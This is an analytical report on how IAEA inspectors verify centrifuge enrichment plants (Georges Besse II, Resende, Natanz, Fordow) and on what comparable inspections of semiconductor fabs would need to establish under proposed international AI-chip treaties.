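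The agency can also check the operator's data against a source it has already authenticated. The IAEA's guide says that authenticating every sensor may not be necessary, because agreement with such a source makes the operator's data more credible. To go undetected, a false weight at a feed station would have to match the accountancy scale's earlier reading for the cylinder, the product and tails that came out, and anything an inspector measured on a surprise visit. The guide warns that retrofitting authentication to ordinary commercial equipment can be difficult and expensive, and that too much data could overwhelm reviewers.

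### Georges Besse II

The fullest use of shared instruments so far is at Georges Besse II, which the French company Orano operates with the same centrifuge technology as Urenco. The IAEA selected the plant for inspection in 2009. At first it carried out the usual monthly inspections, which took a lot of staff time at a plant of this size. Orano, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA had begun working on an alternative in 2008, and the IAEA has used it since November 2020. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, by Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, describes how the alternative works.

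The plant's load cells supply the weight of the cylinder at each feed and withdrawal station every ten minutes. The partners chose this interval and ruled out a direct connection to the load cells because more detailed readings could reveal commercial information and sensitive features of the centrifuge process. The system also collects data from the accountancy scales and instruments that measure the enrichment of the gas.

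The data pass through a link that physically allows traffic in only one direction. Orano had worried that malicious software might travel back from the inspectors' computers into a highly automated plant. The data then go to Euratom's servers, which stand in dedicated rooms with no connection to the outside world. There, a program called Inspector Studio checks whether the flows balance. For any group of cascades, over a period in which the amount of gas inside hardly changes,

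F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w,

where F, P and W are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and f, p and w are their enrichments. If inspectors know all the weights and two of the enrichments, they can calculate the third. In Whitaker's example, 463 kg of natural uranium yields 80 kg of product at 2.87% and 383 kg of tails, so the tails must be at about 0.26%. The program uses this method to calculate the enrichment of individual product and tails cylinders, which inspectors can compare with the declared figures.

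An undeclared feed cylinder would disturb the balance because it would lose weight while connected, and no declared feed would account for the loss. Monitoring these weights is a large improvement over random inspections. The agency would need 81 random visits a year for an even chance of catching an operator who misused a fifth of this plant for three days, whereas each station produces 432 readings in that time.

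Vial and colleagues explain that cylinders have no unique identification, so when inspectors compared the feed stations with the mailbox under the old approach, they could confirm only that the right number of cylinders was attached at that moment.

Inspectors still make unannounced visits to the cascade halls, but they now also use them to verify the data collected in their absence. They check which feed stations are occupied and take gas samples from the main pipes to confirm that the data are genuine and represent what the plant was doing. The computer has replaced most of the routine measurements, though inspectors still measure a small, fixed number of cylinders.

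The operator no longer has to keep cylinders for inspection or swap connected ones during the yearly inventory. The IAEA has cut its inspection days at the plant by 60%. Euratom has not cut its inspection days, because its inspectors maintain the computers and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates. Part of the IAEA's reduction therefore depends on having a second inspectorate on site.

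Euratom's role probably also made the arrangement easier for the owners to accept. Friend reports that European Commission staff, including Euratom's, need security clearance from their host country, while the IAEA's staff have none. Some delegates in 2009 doubted that people without clearance could be trusted with sensitive information, and many thought it unwise to send such data to Vienna. At Georges Besse II, cleared officials keep the data on site, and the IAEA's inspectors analyse them there.

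Vial and colleagues work for the French authorities, the IAEA and Euratom, and they wrote when the approach had been running for only a few months. Their account is good evidence that the system works in a commercial plant and that the plant's owner can accept it. The case that it would detect a determined cheat still rests on reasoning rather than evidence, as it does for the random inspections at Gronau.

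The arrangement also took twelve years to develop. Protecting data collected so close to the sensors required a lot of money and effort. Vial and colleagues suggest that other plants could instead share the weights from their central control system. That would be simpler, but the data would first pass through more of the operator's equipment, so the agency might need additional checks, including on-site inspectors, to trust the data.

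### In use and on trial

Because facility attachments are confidential, published information about which plants have which equipment is patchy and sometimes several years old.

| Addition | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Swipe samples | Routine |
| Cameras at feed and withdrawal stations | In use at Natanz in Iran and, to a limited extent, at Resende in Brazil by 2015 |
| Shared load cells with automatic analysis | In use at Georges Besse II since November 2020 |
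| On-line enrichment monitor | In use since 2016, first at Natanz; further prototypes were on trial at centrifuge plants that year |
| Unattended cylinder station | Prototype, due to go to Vienna for more tests in late 2021 |

The on-line monitor has a potential successor. In January 2026, Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* reported that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had built a prototype that weighs about half as much. It measures the gas and the deposits on the pipe wall separately and at the same time, which should make its results faster and more precise. The laboratory planned to test it over the following months at a new IAEA centre at Capenhurst, and then in the field.

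The centre occupies a retired Urenco centrifuge plant. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes it as a joint project of the IAEA, the United States and the three governments behind Urenco, for testing equipment and training inspectors. It should make instruments easier to develop, because engineers can try them on real centrifuge pipework without interrupting production.

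A test centre cannot entirely replace trials at working plants. All the working groups at the 2009 conference considered such trials essential before inspectors adopted a new technique. This can take a long time. American laboratories worked on the cylinder station for nearly 13 years and tested prototypes at fuel factories in South Carolina and Washington State, but the final full trial, planned for 2020, never took place.

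## How have the rules held up when a state or company resisted?

The six governments of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP) wrote the access rules for their own plants and had good reasons to make them work. Brazil and Iran also built centrifuge plants but had no part in writing the rules. Brazil argued with the IAEA in 2004 over what inspectors could see, and they settled the dispute within the year. Iran has not let inspectors back into its enrichment plants since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

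### Panels at Resende

Brazil's plant at Resende enriches uranium for the country's power reactors. It opened at a bad time, just after A. Q. Khan had admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea (Squassoni and Fite, *Brazil as Litmus Test*). Brazil's own armed forces had once run a secret nuclear programme, and a former president confirmed in 2005 that they had wanted a weapon.

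When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil let them monitor the uranium entering and leaving the plant but barred them from viewing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Inspectors at Almelo had received much the same offer in the 1970s. The IAEA wanted a full view of the cascade hall, and its spokeswoman said that inspectors had to see the centrifuges to be "absolutely sure". The agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

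Brazil replied that its centrifuges ran on two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that competitors would copy the design. It reportedly feared that the two hours' notice it would get under the HSP rules was too short to cover the machines. Officials said the technology was 30% more efficient than that of American enrichment plants, but those plants still used gaseous diffusion, so the comparison proved little. Some critics also said Urenco had tried the same bearings and dropped them.

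In September Brazil proposed a compromise. Panels about two metres high would stay around the centrifuges, but staff would lower them slightly to show the tubes leading in and out. Three inspectors came on those terms on 19 October and looked at the pipes and valves. Inspectors returned in mid-November, and on 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) quotes him as saying it would allow "credible inspections" and reports that he said it would still protect Brazil's commercial secrets.

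The published account of the terms is second-hand. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep shrouding the bearings in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules, presumably so that the casings themselves would hide the bearings. In return, the agency would get extra seals and surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

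NotiSur titled its 2004 article on the October visit *Brazil Stands Firm on Inspections, IAEA Backs Down*. The agency did give up its demand for a full view of the centrifuges, but inspectors look for HEU in the pipes and do not need to examine bearings. The redesigned casings were a better answer than panels, which could hide a pipe as well as the bearings.

### Was a view of the pipes enough?

In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* three days after the October visit, Palmer and Milhollin (2004) argued that inspectors who could not see the centrifuges could hardly rule out a connection to a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil could then stockpile the extra enriched uranium while inspectors believed the plant was less efficient than it was. No rule required the plant to produce any particular amount, so a low declared output would not raise suspicion.

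This is the problem of undeclared feed, which the HSP left open even at plants without panels. Critics of the HSP, as Squassoni and Fite note, complain that inspectors never verify how much each centrifuge can separate, so any operator could understate its plant's output. A clear view of the casings would not solve that problem, but the panels also give an operator a place to hide the connection for undeclared feed. Lowering them far enough to show the tubes removes part of this danger. Surveillance at the declared feed points would not detect a pipe that joins the cascade somewhere else. The criticism of the panels identifies a real gap, though a narrower one than Palmer and Milhollin's phrase "harder—if not impossible" implies.

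The size of the plant also matters. Palmer and Milhollin put its initial capacity at 20,000 SWU a year, enough for five or six warheads if each needed 16 kg of HEU, or three or four by the IAEA's larger significant quantity. An operator who used the whole plant to make HEU would therefore need three to four months to produce enough for one bomb, which leaves time for a few surprise visits to detect the altered pipes. Palmer and Milhollin expected capacity to reach 100,000 SWU a year by 2010, which would cut the time to about three weeks.

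The plant grew much more slowly. *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope* (Kassenova, 2014) reports that only three cascades were running in 2012 and that they made 2,293 kg of uranium enriched to 4%. That took about 13,000 SWU, by the formula for separative work with tails at 0.25%. The compromise has therefore been tested less severely than its critics feared.

Palmer and Milhollin also suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of its centrifuges. Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, had sold centrifuge blueprints to Iraq and then gone to Brazil, where police arrested him in 1996. Brazil's state fuel company called their article speculative, but the navy, which designed the centrifuges, had admitted that Schaab worked on secret projects for the military. The IAEA could not have used this suspicion to get the panels removed, because its model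 agreement protects commercial secrets without requiring a state to show that a design is its own.

The bargain was easier because Brazil also had a second inspectorate. Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants alongside the IAEA, on the model of Euratom. As neighbours and former rivals, the two countries have their own reasons to inspect each other thoroughly. Marzo (2025) counts more than 3,500 ABACC inspections in the two countries, over 350 of them unannounced.

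### What inspectors found at Natanz and Fordow

Inspections did not reveal either of Iran's two best-known enrichment plants. An exile group revealed Natanz in 2002. Iran declared Fordow, built inside a mountain, in 2009, when Western intelligence agencies already knew about it. The HSP rules apply only once a state has told the IAEA where a plant is.

Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and stopped enriching at Fordow. Inspectors could visit Natanz daily, and between visits the agency's new on-line monitor measured the enrichment of the gas there. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and removed the on-line monitor and 27 cameras in June 2022. The monitor had worked as designed, but Iran had accepted it as part of a deal that had since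 failed.

Ordinary inspections under Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement continued and still found discrepancies. On an unannounced visit to Fordow in January 2023, inspectors saw that Iran had connected two cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Swipe samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, above the declared maximum of 60%. Iran said that the enrichment level had briefly fluctuated during startup. In May the agency reported that it had no further questions about the particles.

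The approach in Iran differs from the HSP's, as Boyer and colleagues point out, but the Fordow visit is unusually direct evidence for the methods common to both. Inspectors who arrived without warning recognised a change in the pipework, and they learned from swipe samples about gas that was no longer there. Several governments condemned Iran afterwards, and Iran agreed to more frequent inspections at Fordow. The agency's Board of Governors passed no resolution on the subject at its next meeting.

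Iran took its biggest step toward weapons material openly. From April 2021 it enriched uranium to 60%, and inspectors weighed and measured the product. Boyer had shown in 2014 how quickly such a stock could be enriched to weapons grade. He modelled Natanz as 54 cascades of 164 old-fashioned centrifuges and calculated how long they would need to turn reactor-grade uranium into one significant quantity of HEU. In his model, enriching from 3.5% to 19% took 104 days, reaching 61% took 11 more, and reaching 91% took another two.

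A country that holds uranium enriched to 60% has only one step left to reach weapons grade. In 2014, monthly inspections could have caught Iran well before it got there, because the whole enrichment process would have taken 117 days. By 2025, they would have been too slow if Iran had decided to enrich its 60% stock further, though they could still establish how much it held and where.

In November 2024, IAEA head Rafael Grossi visited both plants in Iran and told the agency's Board that they were under safeguards and regularly inspected (IAEA, 2024). The agency knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran was making, at what enrichment, and in which buildings. Governments disagreed about how to respond, and inspectors could not settle that disagreement.

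### After the bombing

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors have not returned to those sites since. For a while they worked elsewhere in the country, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported that they had inspected many of the facilities the attacks had not affected. War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities.

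By late 2026 the agency could verify very little. Its only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. It could not say where Iran's HEU was. Its last figure, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, dates from June 2025, and Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In Boyer's model, the last enrichment step uses 84 kg per bomb, so the stock would yield enough for five bombs on the first pass and more if Iran re-enriched the leftovers.

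Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Nobody outside Iran can say publicly whether the plant contains centrifuges. If it had 2,900 working centrifuges of the type in Boyer's model, about as many as he assumes for Fordow, the last step to 91% would take roughly six days.

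The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the gap. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran says it will fully resume its obligations once conditions permit, and that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites.

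Both positions have some merit. The safeguards agreement contains no general exemption for a state under threat, and the one-month goal is meant to prevent gaps like the seventeen months this HEU stock has gone unchecked. But inspectors were counting that stock until the attacks stopped them. An inspector's report on a bombed site would also reveal to the attackers what they had missed.

### Machines the operator may not open

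Brazil keeps the centrifuge technology at Resende secret from inspectors, and Kassenova writes that even the state fuel company that runs the machines has no access to it. Brazil's navy owns the technology, builds the machines and leases them to the company.

France and the United States have similar arrangements for Urenco's centrifuges. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), a joint venture between Urenco and the French company now called Orano, supplies the machines as what the industry calls black boxes. Governments had to approve the transfers. A UK Government treaty text refers to a 1992 agreement covering the plant in New Mexico and a 2005 agreement on centrifuge technology that Britain, the Netherlands and Germany made with France.

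An operator can run a plant on these terms because nobody has to open a centrifuge's casing during normal operation. Staff need to know the machine's gas, power and cooling connections and its limits on pressure, temperature and speed, and they need a specialist to call when something fails. They do not need to know what the rotor is made of or how the bearings damp its vibration.

Orano's position is odd because it owns half of the company that makes the centrifuges. In 2010, Boyer and colleagues noted that Urenco and its French competitor shared centrifuge technology but not their techniques for running a plant, such as how they fed in the gas and withdrew the product. Some commercial secrets therefore lie outside the cascade hall, in the areas where inspectors do most of their work.

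Inspectors fit into this arrangement fairly easily because, like the operator, they need access to the outside of the machines and the pipes between them. The technology holder also has to take part, since the operator may not know which features are sensitive. When ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, the speakers came from both the fuel company and the navy's technology centre.

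France and the United States, as nuclear-weapon states, could have refused these safeguards. Boyer and colleagues mention the argument that inspecting new plants in the two countries would use up resources the IAEA needs in states without nuclear weapons. They still favour some equivalent approach at those plants, for the sake of equal treatment.

### Inspectors and insiders

There is no publicly known case of an IAEA inspector leaking a centrifuge design. Palmer and Milhollin, who had good reason to discuss any such case, wrote that the agency had a long history of protecting commercial secrets. Squassoni and Fite mention a leak from the 1990s, in which European legislators released a memorandum by the agency's head of safeguards about his difficult talks with Euratom over new equipment at Urenco's plants. As far as Squassoni and Fite describe it, the memorandum recounted the negotiation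 and contained no machine drawings.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that discovered such a leak might well keep it quiet, and one that received a design from an inspector certainly would. Leaks of small observations, such as the height of a centrifuge casing, would be almost impossible to trace.

The known losses of enrichment secrets came from people who worked in the industry, including Khan and Schaab. Khan worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. In 1974 he spent 16 days at Almelo translating German design documents, and he took what he had learned to Pakistan. He left before the IAEA began inspecting under its agreement with Euratom, so inspection rules could not have affected him either way. Both men had technical training, drawings and time to study them, whereas an inspector has an escort, a fixed route and perhaps an hour,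 and the sensitive records stay at the plant under two seals.

Official inspection reports have also revealed some centrifuge secrets. Boyer built his model of Natanz partly from the IAEA's reports to its Board, which were detailed enough for him to estimate that each machine produced about 1 SWU a year, a figure a commercial owner would want to protect. The agency gave the Board so much detail because Iran was under suspicion, and its confidential reports on Iran regularly reach the press. Reuters and the Associated Press both had the November 2026 report on the day it went to member states. An owner in good standing can expect far less exposure, but it could lose some of that protection if it came under suspicion.

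### What the host state has to supply

The IAEA cannot force its way into a plant, but in 2004 it had leverage over Brazil. Brazil was waiting for the agency to accept the inspection arrangements before it put uranium into the cascades and started the plant, so each month of argument delayed production. The US government helped by saying publicly that it trusted Brazil's intentions while urging it to cooperate. Brazil could therefore let inspectors see the pipes without seeming to admit that it had something to hide.

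Iran's plants were already running when the disputes over access became serious, so the agency had no approval to withhold. The main reward for accepting closer inspection was relief from sanctions, which only governments could grant or take away. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, the country has had no working plant since the bombing, so it has no operations to protect by letting inspectors in.

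A host also has to declare a plant early enough for inspectors to learn its layout. Brazil had not accepted the additional protocol, and Squassoni and Fite write that safeguards at Resende would therefore begin only when nuclear material arrived, but Brazil let inspectors check the design beforehand. At Isfahan the declaration came one day before the planned inspection, so the agency knew the plant existed but had no record of its layout to use for later comparison.

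Iran's objections in 2026 concern the risk that inspection data could help someone attack a plant. The HSP's negotiators did not have to address that risk. They worked out how to keep a design from competitors and would-be builders. Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that inspection data not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". Curtains and agreed routes can hide a bearing, but inspectors must know where a plant is to verify it, and the IAEA cannot promise the host that nobody will attack the plant.

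## What would inspectors have to establish at a chip fab, and how does that differ from uranium?

At an enrichment plant, inspectors try to establish that no declared uranium is missing, that the plant has not processed undeclared uranium, and that no uranium there is enriched above the declared level. A treaty that limited AI chips would need similar assurances about fabs. Several groups have proposed inspections to provide them, but they have said more about why fabs are a good place to check than about how an inspector would check one.

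### What treaty proposals ask of fabs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on the largest AI training runs and that governments move most AI chips into monitored data centres. Under Article VI, a new technical body would coordinate efforts to track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. Monitoring would also cover memory production, testing, packaging and assembly, and AI chip production would stop wherever monitoring was not feasible. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual output so that no country could stockpile chips and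 then withdraw.

Scher and colleagues leave the methods for monitoring a fab to an annex they have not written. For data centres, however, they suggest in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, at sites that a team could reach within 12 hours from an international airport.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who would check that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds any agreed control mechanisms into its chips, and does not make or distribute chips without authorisation. The inspectors would use cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Scher and Thiergart rated these inspections as highly feasible in less than a year.

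Eight months later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave fab inspections only a medium rating, defined as needing significant effort for real-world use. It suggested that inspectors could confirm that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or only authorised designs. Aaron Scher worked on both papers, so the difference between the two ratings probably reflects rough estimates rather than a considered disagreement. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that fab inspections needed some additional research but no fundamentally new technology.

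Trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues warn that it may be politically infeasible for states to check one another's leading-edge chip production. Foundries such as TSMC and designers such as Nvidia stay ahead partly through secrets that inspections could reveal, and their home governments would see such leaks as an economic and even a military risk. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance unless someone develops a way to check production that protects the secrets.

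*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, three of which include fab inspections. It considers the monitoring of chip production technically sufficient today, because a handful of companies dominate each stage and governments could halt production in the worst case. But it sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Objections of these kinds took up much of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project's three years.

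Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, noted that inspectors verify nuclear agreements without learning much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles. He thought it unclear whether AI verification could protect secrets equally well. Scher and his co-authors have since listed measures for fabs, but these do not settle the question. Under limited-frequency unannounced access, an enrichment company knew how often inspectors could enter, how quickly and by what route. A foundry would want to know the same before it agreed to inspections.

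Shutting down a fab could avoid this problem, and Barnett and colleagues give that option their highest rating because satellite images and electricity use can confirm it. But a shutdown would also stop the fab from making phone and car chips. If governments wanted to stop only AI chips, inspectors would have to establish that a working fab was making none, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. That is as hard as checking a fab that is allowed to make AI chips, and for the same reasons.

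### The enrichment objectives applied to chips

Diversion at a fab would mean removing chips that appear in its records. The operator could record working chips as failures and send them to an undeclared data centre instead of destroying them, or falsely report a few boxes as lost between the fab and the packaging plant.

An undeclared run corresponds to enriching undeclared feed. The operator would process unrecorded blank wafers with the same masks and recipes as a declared product, then remove them from the fab. The outcome would be worse than at an enrichment plant, where the extra low-enriched uranium would still need further enrichment. Extra AI wafers need only cutting, packaging and memory, and the chips can then do everything that declared ones can.

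The equivalent of making highly enriched uranium (HEU) is making a forbidden chip and declaring it as a permitted one. A lot declared as phone processors might contain AI processors, or a lot declared as an approved AI chip might contain a more powerful one. The second case matters if a treaty limits the performance of chips as well as their number. The MIRI draft leans toward limiting performance, because it restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips. As with HEU, the operator could make the forbidden product with the machines already in the plant.

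The cap on the number of chips that Barnett and colleagues suggest is meant to prevent undeclared runs, and a list of authorised designs is meant to prevent mislabelling. Neither would reveal diversion, so inspectors would also have to track the chips after they leave the fab.

### Function is harder to measure than enrichment

A detector held against a pipe can identify highly enriched uranium regardless of what the operator declares, because enrichment is a physical property of the material. The enrichment level stays the same until someone processes the material again.

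The MIRI draft defines AI chips by their purpose, as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, and adds other hardware that someone could repurpose. Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest. They therefore base their limits on computing capacity, using a measure called total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. For the H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor that the draft uses as its yardstick, the result is 15,824.

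A chip can also be rated by a single number, but an inspector cannot measure it directly from a wafer. The number depends on how the circuits are laid out, how fast they run, and how many the maker leaves switched on. A company could sell a chip with some circuits disabled and enable them later.

Scher and colleagues write that today's AI chips are easy to tell from others by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Elsewhere in the draft, they say that a chip's function is difficult to discern from its outward characteristics. These claims can both be true, because the memory is added to the processor during packaging, usually at another plant, so an inspector in the fab would not see the most obvious sign of an AI chip. The matrix circuits are already on the wafers, but the inspector would need the design files or a microscope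 to find them.

Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that a leading-edge chip complies with an agreement without destroying it. Such a chip has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. In principle, a laboratory could photograph each layer and then strip it off to expose the next. No one can prove that two chips are identical, so taking apart a few dozen leaves some doubt about the others.

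This objection is serious if inspectors need to rule out a small hidden change, such as a back door in a circuit meant to enforce the treaty, but weaker if they only need to tell an AI processor from a phone processor. A wafer of the largest AI processors carries about sixty big rectangles, while a wafer of phone processors carries several hundred small ones. Anyone who saw the finished wafer could tell which kind it was, although a maker might avoid detection by dividing an AI processor into smaller pieces and joining them during packaging.

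Between these extremes are chips that differ from the approved design mainly in performance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that foundries already see much of their customers' designs, and that specialists can infer performance from a design or by taking a finished chip apart. The foundry could therefore tell what it was making, but inspectors would either be relying on the company they were checking or learning information it had promised its customers to keep secret.

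### Wafers add up, but working chips vary

Inspectors can account for wafers at a fab much as they account for uranium at an enrichment plant. The number of wafers started must equal the total number finished, scrapped and still in process. This balance is more precise than the one for uranium, because inspectors can count wafers exactly but have to weigh uranium.

The trouble begins when inspectors want to count chips. Dust and process faults ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and the share that works depends on the chip's area and the density of defects. A textbook approximation is

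Y = e^(−A·D),

where Y is the yield, A is the area of a chip and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres, with sixty on a wafer. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 67%, or about forty working chips. At 0.07, it is 57%, or about thirty-four.

An operator who achieved the lower defect density but reported the higher one could remove six working chips from every wafer, or 15% of the real output. Over 10,000 wafers, that is about 60,000 chips. Inspectors could not dismiss the reported figure as implausible, because yield changes from month to month as engineers improve a process or something goes wrong. They would need the fab's confidential test results to check it.

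"Working" is also partly a commercial judgment. Designers often include spare circuits, so a chip with a few faults can still sell as a slightly slower model. A chip with too many faults to sell might still be useful to a government that wanted to train AI in secret. Scher and colleagues would treat broken and defective AI chips as working until the technical body certified their destruction. If that rule applied to chips that fail their first tests, an operator would gain much less by misreporting yield.

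An exact count of wafers would not reveal undeclared runs, because the extra wafers would be missing from both the recorded inputs and the recorded outputs. Inspectors could look for other signs of extra production, such as purchases of blank wafers or gas and electricity use. These might reveal a large run, but they would be poor evidence of a small one, since fabs also process many test wafers and engineering lots that never become products.

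Comparing a fab's inputs and outputs would be even less useful for detecting mislabelled chips. At an enrichment plant, changing the enrichment of the product changes the amounts of feed and tails, so a false figure can conflict with the others. A fab uses the same blank wafers and broadly similar amounts of chemicals, power and machine time whether it makes AI processors or phone processors.

### An undeclared run may leave no trace

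Swipe samples reveal what an enrichment plant handled months earlier, and Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. Wafers from an undeclared run contain the same silicon, metals and chemicals as the wafers before and after them, so they would leave the same residue in a machine. Wafers also give off no telltale radiation, and a detector could not distinguish a closed box of AI processors from a box of phone processors.

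Mislabelled chips would leave more evidence than extra copies of a declared chip. A new design needs its own set of masks, usually dozens, which are expensive and have to be made, delivered and stored. To make extra wafers of an approved design, the operator would only have to use the approved masks for longer.

A fab's software keeps a very complete history of each lot, which engineers need to find the cause of defects. In this respect a fab is better documented than a cascade hall. But the operator owns the records and could delete an undeclared lot or give two lots the same number. Anyone with the right permissions can edit a database more easily than an operator can remove every uranium particle from a wall. Employees might notice the altered records, which is one reason to interview them, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

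Finished wafers are also easy to carry. A lot of 25 contains about 3 kg of silicon and fits in a box that one person can lift. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for monitoring production, but that treaty covered much larger objects. Inspectors stood at the gate of a missile factory and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find once they are in computers, because from a distance they look like any other computer hardware.

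### How many chips would matter

The IAEA can plan its inspections around the significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which comes from the physics of nuclear explosives. Chips have no such quantity, because the harm a group of chips can do depends on what people train on them, how good their methods are and how long they are willing to wait.

A treaty could set a numerical threshold. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored data centres, partly because few individuals own that many and partly because smaller groups of chips would be hard to find. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s working at half their theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which it requires monitoring. Reaching 10²⁴ operations, above which it prohibits training, would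 take two years.

The sixteen-chip limit applies to owners, though, and would be too small to be a practical goal for fab inspectors, because a single wafer carries more than twice that many working chips. A closer counterpart to the significant quantity would be the number of chips that could reach a prohibited level of training within a fixed time. On the same assumptions about speed, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, so about 390 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in that time.

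Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that limit the total computation in a training run: the MIRI draft and those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table converts these limits into chips, wafer lots and electricity, assuming forty working chips per wafer and about a kilowatt per chip in a data centre.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Proposed by | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Lots of 25 wafers | Electric power |
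|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 390 | Less than half a lot | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,900 | 4 | 4 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 390,000 | 390 | 390 MW |

The number of hidden wafers that inspectors would have to detect therefore varies a thousandfold between proposals with broadly similar aims. Under the highest limit, an operator would have to hide nearly 10,000 wafers to commit a violation, so inspectors could overlook many errors without missing one. Under the lowest, hiding ten wafers would be enough, and those might go unnoticed among an ordinary month's scrap.

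The number would also change over time, whereas the IAEA has planned around 25 kg for decades. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to produce more capable models from the same amount of computation, so the limit might have to fall. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, the quantity to detect would shrink to about 3% of its original size in five years. Faster chips would reduce the number of wafers further. The MIRI draft would let the head of the technical body change the limits in an emergency for thirty days before the governing council has to approve the change.

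Koopmanschap and Barten argue that controls on fabs weaken as the regulated amount of computing falls, because a country could eventually make enough chips in a small, secret fab. They do not consider this pressing, because a fab for today's AI chips is too large and complex to hide, and even a smaller secret fab would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. They expect chip tracking to remain effective at any threshold, because the authorities would follow each chip from fabrication.

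That holds only if every wafer enters the records. At a declared fab, a lower threshold means a cheating operator has fewer wafers to hide. It also makes the chips harder to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. A 390 MW data centre is far above that level, but one with 390 chips is far below it and would fit in about four shipping containers. Strict limits would therefore rely most on the fab's records and require those records to be the most accurate.

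In the early years, a cheating government might not need a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Hiding some of these would be easier than falsifying a foundry's production. Hidden chips would become less useful as they aged, though, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. A stock of HEU lasts indefinitely, so a government that hid one would never need to replace it.

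### More secrets, and more people who own them

The visible equipment at an enrichment plant is sensitive and the product is not, whereas a fab's closed machines reveal little and its secrets are in the recipes, test results, masks and chips.

The more useful checks reveal more sensitive information. To confirm that a lot contains what its label says, inspectors must learn something about the chip's design. To check for diversion, they need to know the fab's yield. Even declaring how many wafers the fab makes for each customer would reveal confidential order volumes.

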